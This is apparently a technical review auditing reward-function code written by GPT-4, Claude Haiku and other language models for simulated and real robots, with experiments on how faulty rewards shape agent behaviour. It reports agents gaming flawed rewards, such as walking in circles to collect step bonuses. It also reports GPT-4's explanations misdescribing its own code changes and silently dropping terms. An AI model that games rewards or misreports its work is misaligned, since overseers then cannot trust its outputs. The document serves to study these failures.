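A misprint is unlikely, because a related function in the appendix has the same shape, with a threshold of 5 and a constant of 10. GPT-4's explanation there describes the term as a penalty on large angular velocities, meant to encourage stable spinning. An exponential of minus the error works well as a reward because it is largest when the error is smallest. GPT-4 seems to have used the same formula for a penalty, which should be smallest when the excess is smallest. The advice in Eureka's prompt to use exponentials may have encouraged this mistake.

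At a speed of 0.6, an agent can avoid most of the penalty by slowing down slightly or by speeding up a lot. If the simulator measures speed in radians per second, 0.5 is one turn in about 13 seconds, so slowing down would mean turning the object very slowly. The task score counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in succession, which also favours speed. A penalty that worked as described might therefore have lowered the score, and the faulty one could easily pass Eureka's selection by score. In the appendix, the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added its version of the penalty, but Eureka trains only one agent per candidate, so the rise could be due to chance.

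### Two descriptions of one orientation

The same function has a second fault, in the term that measures how far the object is from its target orientation. Simulators usually describe an orientation by four numbers, called a quaternion. Reversing all four signs gives a second description of the same orientation. An object that has not turned has the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0), and after one full turn it can have (−1, 0, 0, 0), although it looks the same.

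The printed formula multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the target's corresponding number, adds the products, and converts the sum into an error between 0 and 1. If the two sets of numbers are the same, the error is 0. If they are the same except that all the signs are reversed, the object is still in exactly the right orientation, but the error is 1 and the hand earns practically no rotation reward.

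This matters only if the simulator lets the sign change, so that the object and the target can have opposite signs. The signs reverse after a full turn if the simulator follows the object's motion continuously, or jump as the object passes a half turn if it always keeps the first number positive. Ignoring the sign of the sum fixes the fault. Expert-written rewards for other tasks in the same appendix use a formula that the sign doesn't affect. The fault did not prevent learning, since the first version of the appendix reward also contains it and still reached a score of 9.29.

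### Six functions compared

The table adds five more functions. It leaves out numbers that came from the task text, such as the robot dog's target speed of 2 metres per second. "Appendix" marks a different reward for the same robot hand. The humanoid reward is the last in a series of versions that GPT-4 revised after a person's comments.

| Function | Constants without a stated reason | Thresholds | Penalties the task text did not request |
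|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka: hand, main figure | 30, 10 and 5 in exponentials; weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | spinning speed 0.5 | spinning faster than 0.5 |
| Eureka: hand, appendix | 0.5 and 10 in exponentials; penalty of 0.5 | fingertip distance 0.1 | any fingertip beyond 0.1 |
| Eureka: humanoid | weight 2 for upright torso; fixed reward of −1 | torso height 1.0; rotation 1.0; tilt 0.25; joint position 0.99 | energy use, joint limits, falling, fast rotation |
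| DrEureka: running robot dog | 5, 5 and 0.1 in exponentials | any joint past its limit | none |
| DrEureka: cube in hand | penalties of 3, 5 and 0.2; a cap of 2.5; an unused 2.5 | spinning speed 0.25 (requested); height at which the cube has fallen | none |
| Text2Reward: faucet, with a worked example | 5 for success; 1 for a grasp; 5 in the distance terms; 0.1 for large actions | joint speed 0.2; grasp angle 30 | large actions |

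All six contain unexplained constants, but so does code written by people. The expert reward that DrEureka is compared with on the running task has twelve terms, with coefficients from 0.6 down to 0.000000005. Comments in generated code can also give a false sense of security. In DrEureka's reward for a robot dog balancing on a yoga ball, a comment calls the constant 7 in the height term "fine-tuned". With heights in metres, standing ten centimetres higher raises that term by only 1.4%. The term therefore works almost entirely as a switch that adds about 1.5 per step while the dog is high enough. This is reasonable for a task about staying up, but it has little to do with how the constant was tuned.

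The appendix reward for the hand has the most serious faults of the six. It was meant to favour fingertips close to the object, but it gives the maximum score to any fingertip more than 0.1 away, then subtracts 0.5 unless all five are within 0.1. If the object's orientation is right and distances are in metres, a hand with all its fingertips 8 centimetres from the object's centre earns 0.45, while a hand that lets go altogether earns 0.5.

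The orientation term is also odd. It pays 1.0 both for a perfect match and for an object that is half a turn away. If the signs of the numbers describing the orientation are reversed, which leaves the orientation itself unchanged, it pays 1.65 for a perfect match. The reward still scored 1.45 on the scale where 1 is as good as the experts' reward. Ma and colleagues print it because it correlates negatively with the expert's reward, and they suggest that such rewards reveal design principles that "may run counter to human intuition". Another explanation is that the code is wrong and happened to work. If the simulator lets the signs differ, the 1.65 still draws the hand towards the correct orientation.

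### Names and explanations that do not match the code

Some faults don't show in the names of the reward terms. The humanoid reward looks up the robot's observations by their position in a list of 108 numbers. Its penalty for having both feet off the ground uses positions 54 and 55. According to the layout printed elsewhere in the paper, those are the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The code also sums the result over all the robots simulated in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty whatever its own feet are doing.

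Another term is meant to reward alternating leg movements, but it rewards the difference between two joint positions at each moment. A robot could get this reward by holding one fixed pose. It would get less by actually alternating its legs, because the difference then passes through zero twice in each cycle.

Terms also disappeared during the revisions that led to this reward. In the third version, GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height. It dropped both in the fourth version without mentioning this in its explanation. The person giving feedback noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back. GPT-4 restored the penalty but not the height bonus, and nobody remarked on the missing bonus. Comparing the two versions line by line would have revealed both omissions.

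GPT-4's explanations can be wrong about the direction of a change. In another Eureka example, GPT-4 revised an expert's reward for two hands that throw and catch an object. It said it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term unchanged, but it halved the rotation coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the distance coefficient from 10 to 12.5. The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64, which makes sense because the task score for catching depends only on distance.

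Even the function that Ma and colleagues present as clean and easy to inspect seems to have a fault. In the task, the hands should push two blocks to separate goals. The generated function tracks the position of only one object and rewards its closeness to both goals. The expert's version is harder to read, with several lines of abandoned code, but it tracks both the left and the right block. The fault is easy to find on inspection because the generated function is readable.

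### Safety instructions and what became of them

DrEureka's task texts are longer and include requests for most of the penalties in the code. For the robot dog, GPT-4 multiplied five terms together, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smooth movement. If any joint passes its limit, the joint term is zero and so is the whole reward for that step. This strongly discourages violations, but a joint barely over its limit is penalized as much as one far over, and the robot gets no reward for improving anything else while the violation lasts. In the expert's reward, the penalty is proportional to the overshoot.

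The cube reward follows its instructions less closely. The instructions include smooth movement, but the code has no term for it. The code defines a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it. A reader who skims the constants at the top would probably conclude that the reward discourages fast spinning, but it encourages it. The hand receives 0.25 at the suggested speed of 0.25 radians per second and 0.88 at 1.25 radians per second. The cap of 2.5 has no effect either, because the term can never exceed 1.25.

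The task text allowed faster rotation, but Ma and colleagues write in the DrEureka paper that the policy is not explicitly rewarded for it. That is true of their task score and the expert's reward, but the generated reward does explicitly reward faster rotation. The task score stops counting at 0.25, so it can't register the extra speed. They appear to have missed this in the generated function, which is a few dozen lines long.

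### Constants copied from an example

Most unexplained constants leave no trace of their origin, but Text2Reward is a partial exception. In one of its settings, the prompt contains a worked example, which is the verified reward code for the most similar other task. Xie and colleagues print the results next to the experts' code for two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a cube to a goal:

| Reward code | For success | For a grasp |
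|---|---|---|
| Expert, lifting | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert, moving | 5 | 1 |
| Generated, lifting | 5 | 1 |
| Generated, moving | 2.25 | 0.25 |

For each of the two tasks, the generated reward uses the numbers from the expert's reward for the other task. Xie and colleagues note that the generated reward for moving the cube did better than the expert's, which had a similar structure but different weights. They take this as a sign that language models can tune such numbers. It looks more likely that GPT-4 copied the numbers from the example. The generated faucet reward also has 5 and 1, although the expert's faucet reward gives 10 for success.

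Copying worked well in these cases. For lifting, 2.25 is the maximum total of the expert's other terms (1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for the grasp and 1 for the height), so the agent never gets less reward for succeeding than for nearly succeeding. The same value also fits the generated reward for moving the cube, whose parts have the same maximum. In a task with an extra bonus of 1, the copied 2.25 would be too small, and the agent would get more reward by stopping just short of success.

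### Unrequested terms that help

Many reward terms are sensible even though the task text doesn't mention them. The closeness term in Eureka's main hand reward gives the agent something to learn from before it can turn the object. For the running robot dog, DrEureka also tested plain Eureka with a task text that mentioned only a speed of 2 metres per second. GPT-4 still added penalties for abrupt actions and for rotation, which an engineer would probably have wanted, though they were not enough on the physical robot. Text2Reward's penalties on large actions come from its general prompt, which the person who types "turn on a faucet" doesn't see and which lists regularisation of the robot's actions among the usual parts of a reward.

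The size of such a penalty can still be arbitrary. The two generated faucet rewards both penalise large actions. When all seven action values are at their limit, the reward written without an example subtracts about 0.026 per step, and the one written with an example subtracts 0.7, which is 26 times as much. GPT-4's output includes no reason for either figure.

An omission can also help. For the task of opening a cabinet door, the reward function written with an example left out the final stage of the expert's version, where the robot steadies the door. According to Xie and colleagues, this made the task easier to learn, and the robot finished it in a slightly different way. The omission is an improvement only if the door doesn't need to be steady.

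### How common the faults are, and whether they mattered

The published code is too small and selective a sample to show how often such faults occur. Eureka could generate up to 11,600 rewards across its 29 tasks, and the paper prints about fifteen. Ma and colleagues chose some to show a successful revision and others because those rewards differed from the expert's, which probably makes oddities more likely. GPT-4 wrote all the functions, and two of the three papers used its March 2023 version. Current models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, or different ones.

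Readers also can't tell from the code whether a fault changed what an agent learned. Several of the faulty functions scored better than the versions they replaced. The closest thing to evidence of an effect is the faucet task, where the reward written with an example did worse than the one written without. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the grasp, because the first function rewards turning the handle only while the robot grips it, whereas the second also allows the robot to push with one side of the gripper. But the two functions differ in many other ways, including the action penalty. Isolating a single fault would require correcting one line, training several agents on each version and comparing their behaviour. None of the three papers reports doing that for the faults described here.

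## Simulation experiments on generated rewards

Finding out what a fault in reward code does requires training agents on both the faulty code and something better. Wang and colleagues did this in 13 simulated environments, with rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Nine of the environments are grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. One of these, DoorKey-8×8, closely resembles the robot, key and door example. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it sees only part of the grid at a time.

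The main comparison is between agents trained on four rewards: the task reward without shaping, a reward Haiku wrote in one attempt, a reward Haiku revised after short trial runs, and a reward written by a person. Most results come from ten seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it shows how much of a result is luck. Each seed also had its own generated reward, so the ten one-attempt runs test ten different pieces of code. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard training algorithm.

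The table gives the percentage of the last 100 training episodes in which the agent succeeded, averaged over seeds.

| Environment | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
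| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In the other two grid worlds, success stayed below 1% whatever the reward. Generated rewards also helped on one of the robot tasks, where a simulated arm reached its target in 77% of episodes instead of 65%.

Haiku's first reward function helped most where the agent could hardly learn without an added reward. It hurt performance on DoorKey-5×5, LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent already learned something from the bare reward. On FourRooms, the agent did worse with any added reward than with none, and worse with the hand-written one than with Haiku's, so the problem there isn't specific to language models. The agent only has to find a goal somewhere in four rooms, with no key or door on the way, so there is probably little for a milestone bonus to reward.

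The average success rate for DoorKey-8×8 was 58.3%, but most of the ten rewards either worked or failed outright. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 47.3 percentage points, close to the figure of about 52 that would result if every run had either always succeeded or always failed, with the same average. A user who generated just one reward would therefore have had a roughly even chance of getting one that worked.

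### What was wrong with the code

Reward flooding is one of two faults that Wang and colleagues found repeatedly. On DoorKey-8×8, for example, an agent walked in circles to collect a bonus of 0.02 per forward step. It earned a high reward but succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

The other common fault is misreading the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, and 0 means "turn left" while 2 means "move forward". Some of the generated code treated these numbers as directions on the map, and some looked up information that the environment doesn't document. These mistakes may not cause a crash. The functions that Wang and colleagues print use a default value when an entry is missing, so a bonus tied to a misspelt entry would never be given. A third fault, a bonus too small to matter, was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary failure to learn. The audit behind these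 categories is qualitative, so it can't show how often a language model makes each mistake.

Haiku gave rewards too often, despite instructions to give each bonus only once. The prompt suggested amounts from 0.1 to 0.3 and provided a memory in which the function could record the bonuses it had already given. In one run that Wang and colleagues print in full, Haiku used the memory correctly for the key bonus (0.2) and the door bonus (0.25). But it also added 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was still locked, and a penalty of 0.02 per step in the last fifth of the episode.

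With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key for a very long time yields a return of up to 1.0. A fully trained agent should still open the door, because the 0.25 reward for doing so plus a goal worth about 1 is slightly more than that. But if an agent hasn't yet found the goal, its estimate of the return from opening the door includes only the 0.25, so holding the key looks better. The trial run reached a 29% success rate.

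After three revisions the same run reached 99%. Wang and colleagues list four improvements, including a tracker that records how far to the right the agent has got, which they say guides exploration. The printed code updates the tracker but never uses it to change the reward, so it can't have guided exploration. The remaining terms are the task reward, 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door, and a penalty of 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps. Most of the gain probably came from deleting the bonus for holding the key. This is only one run, but it is a good example of how easily a plausible name in the code (here "max_x_before_door") can lead people to credit the code with an effect it doesn't have.

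### Whether feedback helps

To test a generated reward, a new agent trains on it for 500 episodes in a probe run. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, a program applies a few rules to the results to produce warnings. For example, a mean reward above 0.5 with success below 20% produces the warning "reward hacking detected", and a low value for both produces a warning that the shaping is too weak. Haiku then receives its old code, the numbers, the warnings and a standing list of common faults, and writes a new version. This happens up to three times before the full training run.

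It could help for several reasons, and Wang and colleagues tried to separate them on the two tasks with the largest gains. Each row shows the success rate as a percentage.

| How the reward was made | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One attempt, with 50% more training for the agent | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Best of three separate attempts, judged by probe runs | 92.3 | 60.1 |
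| Revision with success rate and mean reward only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revision with those numbers and the list of faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revision with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

Telling the model only that its reward did badly, and by how much, was not enough. On KeyCorridor, this feedback led to worse results than a single attempt. The fixed list of faults accounts for most of the improvement. The warnings about the particular run added another 10 and 16 points, but with ten seeds, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

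If a fixed list accounts for most of the improvement, the model could be given it from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with a better prompt, which included the list and a complete description of the interface. With this prompt, revising the first attempts changed Haiku's score from 79.2% to 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 52.1% to 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Claude Opus 5, a larger model, went from 91.1% to 99.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already at 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8, and went from 62.7% to 77.9% on KeyCorridor. None of these six differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The strongest evidence for revision comes from Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where four of ten runs improved, six tied and none got worse.

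With the full description, none of the functions in the comparison misused the interface by using an undocumented field or an invalid action number, either. That fault therefore seems to have come largely from an incomplete prompt, and it should be the easier of the two to prevent.

The KeyCorridor figures are less reliable than the DoorKey ones. Success was 86.7% in the main experiment, but when Wang and colleagues reran the standard procedure during other tests, with three to five seeds each time, it averaged 35, 40, 53, 55 and 71%. In one of those tests, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% when they removed the plain-language event descriptions ("picked up the key") from the interface. They suggest that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rules, but the variation between reruns may be enough to explain the difference.

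### A detector that raised false alarms

One of the most quotable results has the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues switched off the rule that detects reward hacking, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while success on DoorKey-8×8 barely changed. They attribute this to false alarms from the rule, which led Haiku to damage rewards that were working. This is plausible, since an agent early in training can have a decent reward and little success because it has learned to fetch the key but not yet to do the rest of the task.

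But the test had only three seeds. Wang and colleagues also switched off a rule that detects stalled learning, which only applies to probe runs of more than 1,000 episodes. Their runs had 500, so the rule could never produce a warning, and switching it off should have changed nothing. Success on KeyCorridor still fell from 71% to 18%. A difference of 29 points is weak evidence if chance alone can produce one of 53.

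The evidence for false alarms is much stronger on two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops. These tasks have a score but no pass mark, so the program recorded a success rate of zero every time. The runner's mean reward was around 2,000. High reward with no success triggers the rule's warning of reward hacking, so the warning appeared in every round. In response, Haiku removed useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot ended with a score of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the simulator's own reward for the same total number of episodes.

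Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule for these robots with one that follows the trend of the score. The false warnings stopped, but the hopping robot still scored only 472 after a somewhat shorter training run. It mostly needed more training, which revising the reward could not provide.

### Luck in the code and luck in the training

An agent's result depends on both the reward the language model wrote and the randomness of training. Wang and colleagues measured these two effects separately on DoorKey-8×8. When they trained one agent on each of ten generated rewards, using the same training seed, the standard deviation of success was 47.5 percentage points. When they trained ten agents on one reward with different seeds, it was 0.3 percentage points.

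The second number makes training look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary, so a spread of 0.3 mainly shows that the chosen reward led to one of those outcomes. A better experiment ran all 25 combinations of five rewards and five training seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8, with a 95% interval from 66 to 100%. On KeyCorridor the estimate was 50%, but the interval of 0 to 90% rules out very little. The estimates were 19% for the simulated arm and 7% for the hopping robot, again with wide intervals.

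For DoorKey-8×8, at least, this means that repeating a training run with new seeds does little to predict how well the next reward function the model writes will work. A team could get ten successful runs in a row with one generated function, request a new function after a small change to the task, and end up with an agent that walks in circles.

Eureka's search trains only one agent on each candidate reward. If luck in training matters as much on its robot tasks as it seems to for the hopping robot, some candidates win only because their agent had a good run. Eureka trains five more agents on the final reward before reporting a score, so the reported score doesn't depend on a single run, but the choice of winner still does.

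### Success, ranking and safe motion

All these figures measure whether the agent did the task. A reward can produce an agent that does the task but does it roughly, and few experiments on generated rewards have tested for that.

One that did is a course project by two university students. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rewards for a simulated robot arm with two jobs: picking up an object and placing it at a target, and sliding an object across a table to a target. Write d for the distance in metres between object and target, and ‖a‖ for the size of the command sent to the arm. The first attempts were

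pick-and-place: r = 1 if d < 0.05, otherwise r = −d

sliding: r = −d − 0.01‖a‖

Success means that the object ends within 5 centimetres of the target. The first reward jumps from −0.05 to 1 at that distance, but the second has no such jump. The second subtracts 0.06 per step if the object stops 6 centimetres away, which is a failure, and 0.04 if it stops 4 centimetres away, which is a success. The difference of 0.02 is no more than the penalty for a single command of the largest size.

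The students then ran a loop like Eureka's to revise the rewards, and tried several additions meant to make the motion safer. One addition, the physics penalty, subtracts the square of the amount by which commands, changes between commands, or some measures of rough handling exceed a limit. Another keeps the policy close to a reference policy trained on success alone. Besides success, the students measured the correlation between an episode's total reward and whether it succeeded, the share of commands above a size limit, and the share of jerky changes from one command to the next.

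| Task and reward | Success | Correlation | Large commands | Jerky changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, first attempt | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Sliding, revised | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Sliding, physics penalty | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick-and-place, first attempt | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Pick-and-place, revised | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Pick-and-place, physics penalty | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
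| Pick-and-place, near reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The students found less reward hacking than they had expected. Revising a poor reward for sliding raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. Jerky motion also rose, from 8.8% to 14.3%, and a search that selects rewards by success rate would not have prevented this.

The physics penalty gave the best result for sliding and the worst for pick-and-place, where success fell to 3% even though the reward's correlation with success was almost perfect. Success can be rare while the correlation is high because the correlation only describes the episodes that the trained agent produced. If 3 episodes in 100 succeed and those 3 receive clearly higher rewards than the rest, the correlation is close to 1. It doesn't show whether an agent that fails can learn to succeed. Grasping needs contact, lifting and many small corrections, and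 the penalty reduced the reward for all of them, so the agent had little incentive to reach the stage of the task that earns a high reward.

The penalty almost eliminated jerky changes, but large commands rose to 59.2%, although the penalty applied to them too. One possible reason is that an arm that pushes steadily in one direction never changes its command. Another is that the penalty squares the excess, so a command that exceeds the limit by 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.01, even though the statistics count it as a full violation.

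A student project with two simulated tasks is weak evidence. The report doesn't give the spread across repeated training runs, so differences such as that between 37% and 52% may be due to chance. The safety measures describe the commands, not forces or damage. The large differences are harder to dismiss, and a search by success rate would select a result like the one with 93% success, even though jerky changes more than doubled.

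Stronger evidence for the same point comes from training language models as agents, though the rewards there don't involve generated code. *RLVP* (2026) compares training on the outcome alone with training that also penalises breaking rules along the way. The rules don't affect the outcome. For example, calling a customer outside business hours doesn't change whether a billing dispute gets resolved. On a hard benchmark, a small model trained on outcomes alone broke the rules 3.71 times per episode, compared with 0.66 times for one trained with the penalty. Their success rates were low and statistically the same, at 12% and 10%, so the outcome reward couldn't have distinguished the two agents.

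Newer work on generated robot rewards uses measures that the reward doesn't contain. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes a system that revises a robot's reward, its reference motion or both over at most three training runs. People watch the results on 19 tasks and rate how well the robot followed the instruction and how well it moved. Sadikoglu and colleagues wrote criteria for seven simulated tasks based on the robot's physical state, separately from the descriptions given to the language model. Both approaches avoid judging a reward only by its own score, but they still mainly measure the requested behaviour. A rater would probably notice a robot thrashing about but miss an overheating motor.

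### Rewards that disagree with the experts

Eureka's rewards often scored higher than the experts' while correlating weakly, or even negatively, with them. Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 had merely reworded familiar rewards. For each training run on a generated reward, across the nine tasks of the first benchmark, they computed the values that the generated reward and the expert's reward gave to every step the agent took, then correlated the two lists. This differs from the students' correlation, which was between reward and success. The correlation between generated and expert rewards tended to be lower on harder tasks.

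Ma and colleagues see this as good news. Experts find it hard to write a near-optimal reward for a difficult task, which leaves more room for a reward that is both different and better. One of their two printed examples with a negative correlation supports this more than they point out. This reward, for opening a cabinet drawer, has a correlation of −0.30 and a normalised score of 11.98, where 1 is as good as the expert's reward and 0 is as good as training on the task score itself. The task score can't exceed 1, so a normalised score near 12 is possible only if training on the expert's reward and training on the task score gave results within about 8 percentage points of each other. The expert's reward hardly helped, so disagreeing with it is not much of a fault in the generated reward.

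The task score doesn't measure how the robot opens the drawer, so wrenching it open scores the same as sliding it open. The generated drawer reward has three terms. Two depend on the gripper's position and can't exceed 1 each. The third is exp(20 × opening), which is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, the point where the task counts as done. This gives the agent a very strong incentive to pull the drawer open but none to pull gently. If an expert's reward includes terms for smooth or economical motion, a generated reward can differ from it on those terms without scoring any lower in the comparison.

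Ranking candidates by task score still tests the generated code against what the task requires, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, points out. By contrast, Code-as-Monitor, a system whose generated code monitors a robot while it works, tests that code only to confirm that it runs.

The correlations alone can't show which reading is right, because they cover only the states that the agent visited under the generated reward. Once the agent has learned to open the drawer, most steps may come from states where it is already open. Both rewards can score open drawers above closed ones and still score the open-drawer states differently from each other. The exponential also lowers the correlation. If openings were spread evenly between 0 and 0.39, exp(20 × opening) would have a correlation of only 0.76 with the opening itself, although both always rise together.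 The exponential can't make that correlation negative, but a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the two rewards rank states differently.

Each reading is probably true of some rewards. To find out which applies to a given reward, researchers would have to train some agents on it and others on the expert's reward, then compare forces, falls or energy use as well as task scores. The closest the Eureka experiments come to this comparison is a slower humanoid that most viewers preferred, whose gait Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable.

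## Trials on physical robots and with public health data

All of the results above come from simulation, where failures do no physical damage. For DrEureka, Ma and colleagues trained policies on generated rewards in simulation and then ran them on a real robot dog, a Unitree Go1. Other researchers have tried generated rewards on data from a health programme for mothers in India, where a faulty reward would send help to the wrong people.

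### A high score and a fall at the starting line

The dog had to run along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. With v for its forward speed, the task score adds up exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25) over all steps, so it measures speed and nothing else. When the prompt asked only for that speed, GPT-4's final reward was

r = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (speed of rotation)

In simulation, the trained robot dog ran at 1.83 metres per second with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line, so its speed was 0.0 metres per second.

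Scoring in simulation favours this kind of result. Simulated motors don't burn out, so a policy can gain speed by overexerting them or by moving in odd ways that only work in the simulator. Penalties on torque or jerky movement discourage those gains, so candidates without such penalties tend to score higher, and the search keeps those candidates. When Ma and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt, the dog reached only 1.70 metres per second in simulation. Putting the two average speeds into the formula gives roughly 0.70 per step for that dog and 0.89 for the one that fell over.

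The reward written without these instructions had no term for posture, so the dog could drag a hip without losing reward as long as it kept up its speed.

### What the safety instruction adds

An engineer could add the missing penalties by hand but would have to guess their weights, and a penalty that is too strong produces a robot that hardly moves. Ma and colleagues described the desired behaviour in the task text instead and left GPT-4 to weight the penalties. For the running dog, they wrote that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with as little change between actions as possible. The torso should stay upright and near a height of 0.34 metres, and the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. Much of this text describes how a dog should run, including the height, which people supplied.

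The resulting reward penalizes a dragging gait. If the torso is ten centimetres too low, the dog loses 39% of its reward for that step. The experts' reward has a similar penalty. The same error reduces it by 0.006, which is 30% of the maximum reward for matching the target speed.

The instruction changes which reward functions GPT-4 proposes, but the search still chooses among them by a task score that measures only speed. If one candidate did not follow the instruction but produced a faster dog in simulation, the search would have chosen it.

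The instruction for a second task, balancing on a yoga ball, is more explicit. It requires GPT-4 to put safety ahead of performance, to penalise jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors, and to keep these penalties small. It also specifies that any torque term should have a scale near 0.00001. GPT-4 couldn't have worked this out from the source code, because the simulator gets its torques from a neural network trained on logs of a real robot. A wrong guess could have made the penalty far larger than the positive terms in the reward. If twelve motors each exert 20 newton-metres, a weight of 0.1 on the total subtracts 24 per step, while the positive terms in the final reward add up to only about 3.5. The final reward contained no torque term and penalised large and abrupt actions instead.

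### Separating the reward from the physics

DrEureka also changes the physics. During training, the simulator varies friction, mass, motor strength and other properties, so that the policy can't rely on one exact version of the world. This is called domain randomisation, and it could explain the improvement by itself. The speeds on the real track help to separate the two effects:

| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) |
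|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction (plain Eureka) | None | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 settings | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, not told which ranges work | 0.09 |

Plain Eureka and the dog that ran at 1.21 were both trained without randomised physics, so the difference between them must come from the reward. Randomisation chosen by GPT-4 raised the speed from 1.21 to 1.66. With the human-designed randomisation, the generated reward and the experts' reward produced similar speeds, 1.35 and 1.32. DrEureka's advantage over the human design therefore seems to come mostly from its physics settings.

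Ma and colleagues didn't test plain Eureka's reward with randomised physics, so nobody knows whether randomisation alone would have kept the robot dog from falling. They also compared only one final reward written with the safety instruction and one written without it. Wang and colleagues found large differences between rewards written from the same prompt, so a second search might have given different speeds.

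The last row of the table shows that reward code alone is not enough to judge safety. The reward was the same as in the three rows above it, but GPT-4 chose the physics without knowing which ranges the robot could handle. Fifteen of the 16 policies made the robot move in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

DrEureka has no way to tell good policies from bad ones before they reach the robot, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. They ran all 16 policies on the track, and the fastest reached 1.83 metres per second. Testing every policy this way is acceptable for a small robot dog in a laboratory, but it would not be for a car.

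The results for a robot hand turning a cube show why the average policy matters as well as the best. In 20 seconds, the human-designed policy turned the cube by 3.24 radians, the average DrEureka policy by 4.67 and the best by 9.39. (The paper's introduction says the best policy achieved nearly 300% more rotation than the human-designed one, but it achieved 2.9 times as much, or 190% more.) The human-designed policy never dropped the cube, whereas the average DrEureka policy held it for only 16.3 seconds.

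In the laboratory, the robot dog balanced on the yoga ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, on a leash that a person held level to avoid lifting it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on the ball for more than four minutes.

### Robots since DrEureka

Researchers still test newer systems mostly in simulation. Sadikoglu and colleagues ran a finished ROOT policy on a real robot dog to see whether its trot stayed stable, but did not use the hardware results to improve the reward. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports that generated rewards are brittle and often don't follow the instructions accurately, particularly for unusual machines such as four-legged robots with wheels. In its own system, the language model produces a rough trajectory for the robot to imitate, and policies trained this way transferred to hardware. Because the paper is promoting an alternative, its criticism of generated rewards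 deserves somewhat less weight, but it is consistent with the fall at the starting line.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) avoids the risk to hardware by using the generated rewards to score recordings. People steered a real robot by remote control through three tasks, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. In about 96.5% of pairs, the successful recording received the higher average reward. This check takes little effort and can catch gross errors, such as a reversed sign. It can't detect reward hacking, though, because a person steering a robot towards a cube won't try the strange movements that an optimiser would find.

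### Who gets a phone call

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. A live call from a health worker can get a mother to listen again, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call.

Planners model this as a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the problem of a gambler who has a few coins and must choose which machines to play. Each mother is a machine and each call is a coin. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. The bandit is restless because mothers move between these two states even when nobody calls. Planners estimate how much a call to each mother would increase the expected reward, and workers call the mothers with the highest estimates.

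The usual reward is 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for each other mother. A health worker who wants to favour, for example, the oldest mothers needs a different reward. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the worker ask for it in words. Google's Gemini Pro receives the request and a numbered list of features, such as age band, schooling, income and who owns the phone, and writes candidate rewards, each one line long. A simulation then shows how each candidate would spread engagement across the groups. Because there is no task score, Gemini itself uses those figures to choose the candidate that best fits the request, which becomes an example for the next round.

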